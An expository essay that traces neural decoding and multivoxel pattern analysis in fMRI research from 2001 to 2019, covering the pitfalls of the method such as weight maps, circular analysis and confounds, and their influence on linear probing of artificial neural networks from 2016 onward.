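# Neural decoding and multivariate pattern analysis as forerunners of probing in AI models

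## Reading what a person sees from brain activity, 2001 to 2006

Neural decoding infers what a person is seeing, doing or thinking from a recording of their brain activity. Researchers train a simple statistical model on recordings for which they already know the answer, then check whether it labels new recordings correctly. Probing applies the same procedure to an artificial neural network, using the network's activations (the numbers its units produce) instead of brain recordings. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace the idea to neuroscience and date its first uses on artificial networks to around 2016.

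### Voxels, averages and patterns

Most of the early decoding work used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. These changes follow neural activity with a lag of several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, roughly 3 millimetres on a side in the experiments below, and records one number per voxel about every two seconds.

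The older way to analyse these numbers was to test each voxel separately for whether it responded more in one condition than in another. *Pattern-Information fMRI* (Raizada and Kriegeskorte, 2010) calls this "massively univariate" because it covers tens of thousands of voxels but never analyses two of them together. To reduce noise, researchers also smoothed the data across neighbouring voxels or averaged it over a whole region. Smoothing and averaging work well for detecting whether a region becomes more active, but they discard any information in the differences between voxels.

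A made-up example shows the loss. Take a region of three voxels. In one half of the data, pictures of faces evoke the responses (5, 3, 1) and pictures of houses evoke (1, 3, 5). Both average 3, so the regional average cannot tell them apart. Now take a new response to a face from the other half of the data, (4, 4, 1). Its average is 3 as well. But its correlation with the face pattern, a measure from −1 to 1 of how far two lists rise and fall together, is 0.87, and its correlation with the house pattern is −0.87. The pattern gives the right answer where the average gives none. (A test of each voxel alone would have caught this difference too, since the first voxel drops from 5 to 1. Real voxels differ by much less and are much noisier, so it can happen that no single voxel passes a significance test while the whole set separates the conditions.)

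A linear classifier reaches the same result by multiplying each voxel's value by a weight, adding up the products and comparing the sum with a threshold. With weights of 1, 0 and −1 and a threshold of zero, the face pattern scores 4, the house pattern −4 and the new response 3, so the classifier labels the new response a face. Training sets the weights using labelled examples. Each response can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per voxel, which the classifier divides with a flat boundary.

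With hundreds of voxels and only a few dozen examples, some set of weights will nearly always separate the training data, even if only by fitting noise. So researchers test a classifier on data it was not trained on. In the usual method, cross-validation, they hold out one run (an unbroken stretch of scanning), train on the other runs, test on the held-out run, and repeat until they have tested on every run. They compare the accuracy with chance, which is 50% for two equally frequent conditions and 12.5% for eight. Information is "decodable" if the classifier reliably beats chance on the held-out data.

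Raizada and Kriegeskorte point out that "decoding" sounds like a stronger claim than it is. If a region responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, one can already "decode" faces from its average activity, and the claim amounts to a statistical dependency between stimulus and response. The new element after 2001 was the joint analysis of many voxels.

### Haxby's experiment

By the late 1990s, brain imaging had identified the fusiform face area, which responds most to faces, and the parahippocampal place area, which responds most to places. Both are in ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. Some researchers thought these areas were specialised for particular categories. Others thought they were specialised for kinds of processing, with the face area serving expert recognition of individual items of any sort. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed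 and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, argued instead that this cortex represents every category by a pattern spread over a wide area, in which weak responses carry information as well as strong ones. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Visual Recognition Study that Led to New fMRI Analysis Technique* (2013), Haxby was motivated by the idea that people can categorise faces and objects in too many ways for each category to have its own region.

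Only the third view implies that we should be able to tell which category a person is looking at even from cortex that responds most strongly to something else.

Six people viewed grey-scale pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes and bottles, plus scrambled images, while watching for repetitions. Each person completed twelve runs, each with one 24-second block per category. Haxby and colleagues kept the voxels in ventral temporal cortex whose responses differed by category, subtracted each voxel's mean across categories, and computed one pattern per category from the even runs and another from the odd runs. They then compared categories in pairs. To compare chairs with shoes, for example, they correlated the even-run chair pattern with the odd-run chair pattern (within-category) and with the odd-run shoe pattern (between-category). They counted an identification as correct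 if the within-category correlation was higher, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Voxels in the analysis | Correct pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|
| All category-sensitive voxels in ventral temporal cortex | 96% |
| Without voxels that responded most to either category in the pair | 94% |
| Without those voxels and their neighbours | 92% |
| Only voxels that responded most to small man-made objects | 94% |
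| Only voxels that responded most to houses | 93% |
| Only voxels that responded most to cats | 85% |
| Only voxels that responded most to faces | 83% |

Pairwise comparison is a lenient test. Haxby and colleagues also ran a stricter one, in which the within-category correlation had to exceed the correlations with all seven other categories. This happened in 83% of cases, against a chance level of 12.5%. The rate was 100% for faces, houses and scrambled pictures, and 67% for bottles and scissors.

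The 94% accuracy bears most directly on the dispute because it was measured after removing the voxels that responded most strongly to either category. Accuracy barely fell, so the information cannot be only in those voxels. But fMRI blurs, and their signal could have leaked into neighbouring voxels, so the researchers removed the neighbours too. This excluded 58% of the voxels on average, and accuracy fell only to 92%.

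The 83% average for the face-responsive region includes 99% for houses and 70% for shoes, and the figure for shoes was not reliably better than chance. *Beyond mind-reading* (Norman, Polyn and colleagues, 2006), a review to which Haxby contributed, cites later work in which voxels in the fusiform face area did not appear to distinguish shoes from bottles. It calls the representation "partially distributed", which seems about right. The experiment is strong evidence that the face-responsive region carries information about more than faces, but much weaker evidence that all of this cortex contributes equally to representing everything. Haxby and colleagues also left open how brain damage can take away the recognition of faces in particular, as in prosopagnosia, if information about every category is so widespread.

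Photographs of houses may resemble one another in brightness, contrast or fineness of detail, so a decoder could identify them from brain activity that reflects only those features. To test this possibility, Haxby and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which people had seen both photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. They identified the responses to drawings by their similarity to the responses to photographs, and vice versa. Even when they excluded the cortex that responded most to either category in the pair, 96% of the comparisons were correct.

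This is an early example of a check that recurs throughout the later literature, in which researchers fit the decoder under one set of conditions and test it under another where the suspected shortcut is missing. The check is better at ruling out brightness and contrast than shape, because a drawn house and a photographed house share an outline. The test was also easy because the three categories, faces, houses and chairs, are so different from one another.

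### From correlation to trained classifiers

Reading a variable out of many weakly informative responses was already an old idea in electrophysiology, where researchers record neurons directly with electrodes. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) trained monkeys to reach for eight targets in three-dimensional space while recording from the motor cortex. For 224 neurons, the firing rate followed the rule *b* + *k* cos θ, where θ is the angle between the movement and the neuron's preferred direction, and *b* and *k* are constants for that neuron. Because a cosine falls off slowly, one neuron's firing rate gives little information about the arm's direction. Georgopoulos and colleagues therefore gave each neuron an arrow along its preferred direction, scaled it by how far the firing rate departed from *b*, and added up all 224 arrows.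 The sum pointed very close to the actual direction of movement. They suggested using this "population vector" to follow the brain's planning before the arm moves, and happened to call it "a probe", the term later used in AI research.

The next step in fMRI was to replace Haxby's correlations with classifiers that learn their weights. A correlation does not account for how reliable each voxel is. A trained classifier can give noisy voxels less weight, and it can cancel noise that two voxels share by subtracting one from the other. Cox and Savoy (2003), in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, trained linear discriminants and support vector machines (a type of classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side) to distinguish ten categories of object. Twenty seconds of data were enough for a classification. The patterns were stable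 between sessions, as classifiers trained in one session did equally well on data from the same person more than a week later.

Cox and Savoy also found that accuracy was highest when they included lower visual areas, which process simple features such as edges. Tong and Pratte (2012), in *Decoding Patterns of Human Brain Activity*, conclude from this that decoding "shoe" from a region does not establish that the region represents the category, because object categories almost always differ in simple features too.

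Around the same time, Mitchell and colleagues (2004) trained classifiers to tell whether a person was looking at a picture or a sentence. But *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (Kamitani and Tong, 2005) probably did the most to change expectations of fMRI. Kamitani and Tong set out to decode the orientation of a striped pattern, or grating. This should have been impossible, because the columns of cortex that prefer a given orientation are less than about half a millimetre wide in monkeys, far smaller than a 3-millimetre voxel. They guessed that the columns inside each voxel are unevenly distributed, so that each voxel has a slight bias towards some orientation, and that a classifier could combine hundreds of these biases into a sharp signal.

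Four people viewed gratings at eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, for 16 seconds at a time. The researchers shifted the stripes at random from flash to flash so that the brightness at any one point did not indicate the orientation. They trained linear support vector machines on pairs of orientations and combined these into eight detectors, one for each orientation. Each detector computed a weighted sum of the voxels plus a constant, and the predicted orientation was that of the detector with the highest output. The researchers tested the method on one run at a time after training on the others.

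With 400 voxels from the first two visual areas, V1 and V2, the typical error (root mean square) for the four participants was 17.9, 21.0, 22.2 and 31.2 degrees, compared with about 53 for guessing. Most mistakes were to a neighbouring orientation, although the training had not specified which orientations were neighbours. For two participants, the researchers trained the decoder on data from one day and tested it on data from another, 31 and 40 days apart, and the errors hardly grew. Accuracy declined from V1 and V2 to higher visual areas and was at chance in MT+, an area that processes motion. This pattern was consistent with earlier electrode recordings in monkeys.

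Eye movements could also have explained the result, since people's eyes might drift along the stripes. To test this, Kamitani and Tong showed separate gratings to the left and right halves of the visual field. Activity in each hemisphere revealed the orientation of the grating on the opposite side, which that hemisphere processes, with 96.1% accuracy. For the grating on the same side, accuracy was 54.9%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Eye movements would have affected both, so they could not explain the difference. Researchers have argued since then about whether the signal comes from the columns.

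In a last experiment, they trained a decoder on single gratings tilted at 45 or 135 degrees, then showed participants the two gratings on top of each other and told them to attend to one. The image was the same whichever grating a participant attended to, but the decoder identified the attended one almost 80% of the time, where chance was 50%. Tong and Pratte later used this distinction to separate "brain reading" from "mind reading". An experimenter could look over someone's shoulder to see which picture they are looking at, but could not see what they are attending to that way.

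### The argument for linear readout

By 2006 there was enough of this work for Norman and colleagues to review it, under the name multi-voxel pattern analysis, or MVPA. Haxby (2012) recalls in *Multivariate pattern analysis of fMRI* that the method got its name only after it was already in use. The review divided the method into four steps: select the voxels, assemble the data into labelled patterns, train a classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. Researchers typically did this for each person separately, because the fine patterns differ from brain to brain.

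The review also describes an experiment that decoded what people were remembering rather than seeing. Researchers trained a classifier on brain activity recorded while people studied faces, places and objects, then ran it while they recalled them freely. The pattern for a category began to reappear about five seconds before the person named an item from it.

Nearly all of these studies used linear classifiers. The choice was partly practical, since Norman and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy from nonlinear ones, and partly a matter of principle.

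Kamitani and Tong gave the argument against nonlinear classifiers, which can respond to combinations of voxels. Suppose two voxels are both high or both low in one mental state, and in the other state one is high and the other low. Neither voxel alone carries any information about the state, and no weighted sum separates the two cases, but a nonlinear classifier can learn the rule. Such a classifier may therefore be doing the computation that researchers want to attribute to the brain. Tong and Pratte pointed out that, because everything a person sees passes through the retina, a complex enough classifier on retinal activity could detect a cartoon of Bart Simpson, although the retina contains no such detector. Kamitani and Tong tested their linear method on their own stimuli and found that it performed poorly on the raw pixels of the gratings, but succeeded once they passed the images through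 nonlinear orientation filters, similar to neurons in V1. Since the same linear method worked on the fMRI data, the nonlinear step must already have happened in the brain.

The positive half starts from a standard simplified model of a neuron, which multiplies each input by the strength of a synapse, adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. A linear classifier does the same arithmetic. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* (2020), a study of monkeys, compares the classifier's weights to synaptic strengths and its decision boundary to the spiking threshold. If a linear classifier can extract a category from a pattern of activity, then one neuron receiving that pattern could do so too. As Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reconstruct the reasoning in *Decoding the Brain*, researchers then took linearly decodable information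 to be "explicit", meaning already in a format that the next stage of the brain can use, whereas the retina contains information about objects but in a poor format. Some even defined explicit representation by linear decodability.

This appealing argument gave decoding a significance beyond prediction, but it relies on an idealisation. Real neurons perform nonlinear operations in their dendrites, the branches that receive their inputs, so Ivanova and colleagues note that a brain may be able to use information that a linear classifier misses. No neuron receives voxels as its input, and a classifier may also add together signals that the brain never combines. In Tong and Pratte's example, a classifier on whole-brain activity could tell a red rose with a floral scent from one that smells of lemon by using visual and olfactory cortex together, even if no part of the brain joins colour to smell.

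Even where the idealisation holds, the argument shows only that a downstream neuron *could* read the information, not that one does. When Norman and colleagues wrote that a region "represents" something, they meant only that it carries information about that thing, and they added that this does not guarantee that the region plays any causal role in behaviour.

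## What a successful brain decoder does not show, 2006 to 2019

A decoder that beats chance shows that activity in a region carries information about a stimulus. Many researchers wanted to conclude more, such as that the region represents the stimulus or that the voxels with the largest weights are the ones that matter. Over the decade after 2006, neuroscientists and philosophers worked out why neither conclusion follows. They also found that some decoding results were not even evidence that the region carried information about the stimulus.

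### Information the brain may not use

Tong and Pratte's example of the retina, from which a complex enough classifier could detect a cartoon character, is one case of a general rule. The rule is a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let S be the stimulus, R the activity in the retina and C the activity in the cortex. If the stimulus affects the cortex only through the retina, then

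I(S; C) ≤ I(S; R)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If two pictures cause identical activity in the retina, no later stage can recover the difference between them. So the visual system adds no information about the picture, and what it changes must be the format. (The inequality limits the neural activity, not the scores of decoders. A decoder can do better on cortex than on the retina because a linear classifier can use only some formats, and because scanners record some regions better than others.)

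Ritchie and colleagues coined the term "decoder's dictum" for the assumption that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. By a representation they mean an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of what it carries. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, thought that researchers who use linear classifiers avoid the mistake of crediting a region like the retina with representing whatever can be decoded from it. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false even for linear classifiers. Although these classifiers are simple, they can use any difference between conditions that a weighted sum will pick up, including differences that play no part in the brain's own processing.

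Their main example is the decoding of orientation from primary visual cortex, V1. Nobody doubts that V1 represents orientation. The dispute is over whether the classifier reads that representation, and there are at least three explanations of its success:

- Each voxel samples the orientation columns unevenly, as Kamitani and Tong supposed.
- V1 contains a map of the visual field, and responses on this map are slightly stronger to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. A tilted grating would then produce a coarse pattern across the map, which a scanner could detect without picking up any trace of the columns.
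- The signal comes from the edges of the grating, where the stripes meet the background. (A 2017 experiment with Ritchie among its authors concluded that edges are not necessary.)

If either of the last two is right, the classifier gives the correct answer for a reason that has little to do with how V1 encodes orientation. V1 is also a favourable case, because researchers already knew from electrode recordings what it represents. For most of the brain, they have no such knowledge to check a decoder against.

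Ranking V1 and MT+ by how accurately motion can be decoded from them would get their roles in processing motion backwards. Most cells in MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the neurons in V1 are sensitive to motion. Yet one fMRI study that Ritchie and colleagues cite decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT+. A later study traced the difference to a bias that MT+ lacks in how early visual areas respond to different directions.

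A failure to decode information is also unreliable evidence that a brain area lacks it. In part of the macaque brain that processes faces, single neurons strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but researchers could not decode the face's identity from fMRI of the same area.

fMRI is a blurry and indirect measure, which probably explains much of the problem for motion. But the problem also arises with electrode recordings. *The challenges of neural mind-reading paradigms* (Vilarroya, 2013) describes a case in which a classifier used such recordings to distinguish macaques' neural responses to stimuli that the macaques could not tell apart. Better measurement would not help there, because the information was present and the animals apparently did not use it.

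Ritchie and colleagues consider several replies, including that no working scientist believes the dictum. They answer by quoting leading researchers from across the field's history, though they grant that some studies make a more modest claim. For example, researchers who decode an attended grating from V1 to show that attention affects early vision are making a claim about processing, not about what V1 represents. Another reply is to trust only the regions where decoding works best, but the motion results rule this out.

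Comparing decoding with behaviour is a more promising way to tell whether the brain uses the decoded information. Williams and colleagues (2007) recorded fMRI while people judged shapes. They could decode the shape's category from both early visual cortex and the lateral occipital complex, a higher area involved in recognising objects. In the higher area they could decode it only on trials where the person answered correctly, while in early visual cortex decoding did not differ between correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that only the information in the higher area guides the answer.

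Ritchie and colleagues accept a correlation with behaviour as useful evidence but do not think it is enough. Information in a region can correlate with behaviour only because the region feeds later ones, which must convert the information into another format before it can guide behaviour. For instance, activity in V1 predicts whether a person perceives a certain visual illusion, but V1 can influence what people see without representing everything they see.

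They propose requiring that the geometry of the activity predict behaviour by way of a psychological model. One test checks whether pictures that people judge to be similar also evoke similar patterns of activity. Another uses distance from the classifier's decision boundary. In standard models of decision-making, people respond faster when the evidence is far from the boundary between two answers. Two studies by Carlson and Ritchie found that people did respond faster when their activity patterns were further from a classifier's boundary.

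This test is harder to pass by accident than a test of accuracy alone. But it is still correlational, so a region could presumably share the geometry that drives behaviour without driving the behaviour itself. Ritchie and colleagues say their examples suggest a direction for future work but do not settle what any region represents.

### Weights that cancel noise

A trained classifier's weights do not reliably show where the signal is in the brain, though researchers often display them as a map on the assumption that large weights mark those places. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a classifier can give a large weight to a voxel with no signal and a small weight to one with a strong signal.

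Their simplest example has two channels, where a channel is any single measurement, such as a voxel or an electrode. Channel 1 records the signal plus interference from the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Channel 2 gets as strong a weight as channel 1, although it records none of the signal.

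In a second example, the useless channel gets the larger weight. Channel 1 has a mean of 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 has a mean of zero in both. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30, so noise that raises channel 1 tends to lower channel 2. The best classifier for data like these is linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the inverse of the noise covariance matrix by the difference between the two means. This gives weights proportional to (1, 2).

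For example, noise in a measurement from the first condition might lower channel 1 from 1.5 to −0.1 and raise channel 2 from 0 to 0.5. With a threshold of zero, channel 1 alone would give the wrong answer, but the weighted sum, −0.1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.9, would give the right one. Over many measurements, the weighted sum has the same means as channel 1, but adding channel 2 reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42. If the two conditions are equally frequent, accuracy rises from about 93% to about 99%.

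Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they let the signal through and suppress the noise. What a neuroscientist usually wants to see on a map is the activation pattern: how strongly, and with what sign, the signal shows up in each channel. One can be calculated from the other. Let *x* be the list of channel values, with their means subtracted, and *w* the filter, so that the decoder's output is *ŝ* = *w*ᵀ*x*. Now describe the data in the opposite direction:

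*x* = *aŝ* + *ε*

Here *a* is the activation pattern and *ε* is everything in the data that does not correlate with *ŝ*. Take the covariance of both sides with *ŝ*. The left side becomes Σ*w*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. On the right, *ε* drops out and leaves *a* Var(*ŝ*). Therefore

*a* = Σ*w* / Var(*ŝ*)

Only the relative sizes of the entries matter for a map, so it is enough to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix. In the example, this gives 1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42 for channel 1 and −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0 for channel 2. The activation pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly places the whole signal in channel 1. (Strictly, Σ should also include the variance due to the difference between conditions. That changes the result to (2.67, 0), which is the same pattern on a different scale.)

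Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels, in which a weak signal overlapped with a much stronger distractor. The filters' correlation with the true activation pattern ranged from 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the type of classifier. After the conversion, it ranged from 0.96 to 0.99. All the filters put large weights in a corner of the grid that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

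A popular remedy had been to force most of the weights to zero, in the hope that the remaining weights would mark the important voxels. The simulations included such a classifier, and its filter was also misleading. A few non-zero weights can be enough to extract a signal that is present in many channels. Extracting a signal confined to one channel may also require non-zero weights on many channels.

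The conversion has limits of its own. It shows where the decoder's output appears in the data, so a poor decoder produces a noisy activation pattern. It also highlights channels that carry anything correlated with the signal. For linear discriminant analysis, the activation pattern is the difference between the two condition means in each channel. Researchers trying to locate a signal could have computed this difference one voxel at a time without a decoder, using the kind of analysis that decoding had replaced.

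The filter is still useful for prediction. Haufe and colleagues contrast two users of brain data. Someone building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs accurate predictions and should use whatever weights produce them, including weights on channels that only help to cancel noise. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a function is located, and could remove the wrong tissue by following the filter. Neuroscientists mostly want to locate functions, as the surgeon does, although decoding was built for prediction.

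### Effects that are not there

The problems so far concern decoders that have found real information, but brain imaging also gives researchers many opportunities to mistake noise for information. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They tested each voxel separately for a difference between photographs and rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the common threshold of p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

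At that threshold, about one test in a thousand succeeds by chance, so we would expect about eight false positives here and about 130 in a typical scan of 130,000 voxels. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons limit either the chance of any false positive or the expected share of false positives among the findings. With either correction, no voxel in the salmon was significant. All the major software packages already offered such corrections, but not all researchers used them. In the journal article that followed, Bennett and colleagues reported that 74% of the relevant 2008 studies in *NeuroImage* used them, compared with 9 of 42 presenters at one conference poster session. The salmon analysis involved no decoder, but anyone who trains a classifier at thousands of locations in the brain can also expect some to succeed by chance.

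Circular analysis is a separate error that can invalidate decoding results even when the decoder is tested on held-out data, the check that decoding relies on. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues demonstrated it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), using fMRI data from people who viewed objects while judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data, including the runs later used for testing, to select voxels that differed between any two conditions. They then trained the decoder on odd runs and tested it on even runs. The decoder identified both the object's category and which judgment the person was making with over 90% accuracy.

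The decoder did equally well on random numbers. The researchers had used all the data to select voxels, so they had picked those whose noise happened to favour the same condition in both the training and test halves, and the test data were no longer independent. When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, which showed that this apparent discovery was entirely an artefact. Accuracy for the category fell to about 75% but remained significant, so that effect was real but had been inflated.

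Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found that 42% of the papers included at least one analysis that used the same data for both selection and testing. They did not think that all these papers were wrong in their main claims, since the distortion may often be small or affect a side issue. But the error tends to make results look better, so authors and reviewers have little incentive to notice it.

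Independent test data do not protect against confounds, which are real differences between conditions other than the one under study. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, pointed out that decoding lets in confounds that conventional analysis removes. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *fMRI*, illustrates this with an experiment in which people imagine apples or bananas. If half of them find apples harder to imagine and half find bananas harder, a brain area that responds to effort will be more active for apples in the first group and for bananas in the second. The difference averages to zero across everyone, so a conventional analysis correctly finds nothing. But researchers usually train a separate classifier for each person, and each classifier learns whichever direction holds for that person. If each scores 70%, the group average is also 70%, because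 accuracy does not reflect the direction of the effect and opposite effects cannot cancel. The area then seems to encode fruit, although it is responding to effort.

Todd and colleagues found this in their own experiment on how the brain represents rules, such as which button to press for which stimulus. Several recent studies had decoded rules from prefrontal cortex where conventional analysis showed no effect, and the new data gave the same result. The rules were equally difficult on average, but individual participants were faster with one rule than another. After the researchers removed the effect of reaction time by linear regression, the decoder no longer worked.

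Decoding may sometimes succeed where older methods fail because it is more sensitive, but Todd and colleagues showed that a confound can produce the same combination of results. Regression helps only with confounds that researchers have thought of and measured. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) still described ambiguity about which source of information a decoder uses as a fundamental limitation of the method. Someone who only wants to predict which rule a person is following can ignore the problem, because reaction time works as well as any other clue.

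### Predicting activity from the stimulus

An encoding model works in the opposite direction from a decoder, predicting brain activity from properties of the stimulus. Naselaris and colleagues describe one that Kay and colleagues (2008) built in the same laboratory from responses to photographs of natural scenes. Kay and colleagues first converted each photograph into a list of features, the strength of striped patches at many positions, orientations and scales. This step is nonlinear and the same for every voxel. Then, for each voxel, they used linear regression to find the feature weights that best predicted its activity, and they tested the predictions on new photographs.

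Each choice of features is a hypothesis about what a voxel responds to, and researchers can test rival hypotheses on the same data. Naselaris and colleagues did this in 2009 by fitting a second model, based on the category of the scene, to the responses that Kay and colleagues had collected. The model based on striped patches predicted responses well in early visual areas, and the category model did so in higher ones.

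Their review compares the two directions on five questions that researchers commonly ask about a brain region:

| Question | Encoding model | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Does the region contain information about certain features? | Yes | Yes |
| Does that information matter for behaviour? | Hard to test | Can compare decoded answers with the person's own |
| Which regions contain more of it? | Yes | Yes |
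| Which features does a region favour? | Yes | Difficult |
| What is the complete list of features it represents? | In principle | No |

The fourth row differs because encoding models all predict voxel activity, so their scores are directly comparable. Decoders can predict different features, and there is no obvious way to compare 80% accuracy on categories with a correlation of 0.5 on the strength of striped patches.

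The difference in the last row arises because researchers can estimate how much of a voxel's activity an encoding model has left to explain. Repeating the same stimulus shows how much of the activity is noise, and if the model predicts all the rest, no further feature can improve it. A perfect decoder doesn't rule out further features, because the same activity might allow perfect decoding of any number of others that nobody has tried. No encoding model had come close to predicting everything except the noise, so the advantage was largely theoretical.

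The third row is more doubtful than the review suggests. Naselaris and colleagues consider it legitimate to conclude that the region with the higher decoding accuracy contains more information, but the results for motion in V1 and MT+ give reason to doubt that this holds for the neurons themselves. Encoding models fitted to fMRI data depend on the same blurred signal. They are also open to confounds, because two features that occur together in the stimuli will both predict a voxel's response.

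Haufe and colleagues' correction also fits this approach. Their activation pattern is the set of weights in a simple encoding model whose only feature is the decoder's output, which is why the pattern, unlike the filter, can be read as a map.

Naselaris and colleagues recommend fitting an encoding model to every voxel first and then deriving a decoder from it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of certain features given the activity is proportional to the probability of the activity given those features, multiplied by how common the features are. Deriving an encoding model from a decoder is much harder.

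## Classifiers on the layers of artificial networks, 2016 to 2021

In 2016 several research groups began training classifiers on the activations of artificial networks, much as neuroscientists had trained them on voxels. An artificial network consists of layers of units, with each layer feeding the next. Each unit typically multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The networks in this section all date from before 2021 and are long out of date, so the results are of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods.

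### How to build a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer of a language network carries information about the tense of a sentence. The procedure is:

1. Take a trained network and freeze it, so that nothing done later can change its weights.
2. Run a few thousand sentences through it and record the activations of one layer. Each sentence gives one list of numbers.
3. Label each sentence as past or present.
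4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the list. This classifier is the probe.
5. Test the probe on sentences that were not in the training set, and compare its accuracy with chance.
6. Repeat with a new probe for every other layer.

A unit corresponds to a voxel, a layer to a brain region, and the input sentence to the stimulus. The data from a network are much better than a scanner's because a researcher can record every unit exactly and run as many sentences as they like, whereas a voxel gives a noisy signal that combines a great many neurons.

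The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probe computes

softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *W* holds one row of weights for each possible label, *b* is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For a linear probe this problem is convex, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

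Like neuroscientists choosing voxels, Alain and Bengio had to reduce the number of inputs. Some early layers of Inception v3, an image network, have a few million units, and a probe reading all of them to predict one of 1,000 labels would need more storage than the network. They kept 1,000 randomly chosen units per layer.

They tested their probes on networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of the photographs, barely better than guessing. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. In Inception v3, the error also fell almost continuously with depth.

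Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, which implies that later layers cannot contain more information about the input photograph than earlier ones. They conclude that the purpose of a network is to put information into a usable form. For example, they compare a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would let someone recognize the lion in time to escape. Training optimizes linear separability of the categories only at the last layer, so its steady increase across the earlier layers is a by-product.

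Neuroscientists had made the same argument about the visual system, but with less certainty about which area feeds which. Alain and Bengio also had a simpler case, since their probes predicted the categories the network was trained to output, so nobody needed to ask whether the network had any use for that information. That question came up soon afterward, when researchers working on language began probing for properties that networks had never been trained to report.

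### Probing sentences

Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, compared three methods of turning a sentence into a single list of numbers, or vector, to see whether the vector contained information about who does what to whom. Two methods average the vectors of the individual words, while the third, Skip-Thought, uses a network that reads the words in order. All the test sentences contained the word "school", and a linear classifier had to tell from the vector whether the school was performing the action or undergoing it. The classifier was right 91% of the time with Skip-Thought and 48% and 49% with the averages, where chance was about 50%. The averages should fail, since "the school hired the professor" and "the professor hired the school" have the same average.

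In the same year, Adi, Kermany and colleagues got a less clear result in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016). They trained a classifier to predict which of two words came first in a sentence, given the two words and the sentence's vector. The classifier was 91% accurate with vectors from a network that reads words in order, but it was also 70% accurate with averaged word vectors, which don't record word order.

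To find out why, Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and trained the classifier on the two words alone. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points, because some words usually come before others in English and the classifier had learned this from its training examples. When the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence, accuracy with the averages fell to chance. Todd and colleagues had described this kind of confound in brain decoding three years earlier. Testing on held-out sentences does not expose it, because those sentences follow the same word-order patterns.

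### Borrowing and independent invention

Ivanova and colleagues trace probing to neuroscience and name the three papers above among those that introduced it to artificial networks. The dates support this account, since Cox and Savoy had trained classifiers on voxels by 2003. Whether the 2016 groups got the idea from neuroscience varies by group.

The strongest evidence that probing borrowed from neural decoding comes from Ettinger's work. Ettinger's 2016 paper notes that its method "resembles" the decoding of brain activity in studies of language, and cites a 2015 brain study by Frankland and Greene. The 2018 follow-up by Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, describes the approach as "inspired by" multivariate pattern analysis and cites Haxby.

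Ettinger and colleagues adopted both the classifier and experimental controls, which they credit to cognitive neuroscience and psycholinguistics. They generated their own sentences so that no word or construction would reveal the answer, and tested the classifier on noun-verb pairs that were not in its training data. They also ran every task that depends on word order on averaged word vectors, which do not preserve that order, so above-chance accuracy would indicate a flaw in the sentences. They added this last check partly because of the 70% accuracy that Adi and colleagues had found.

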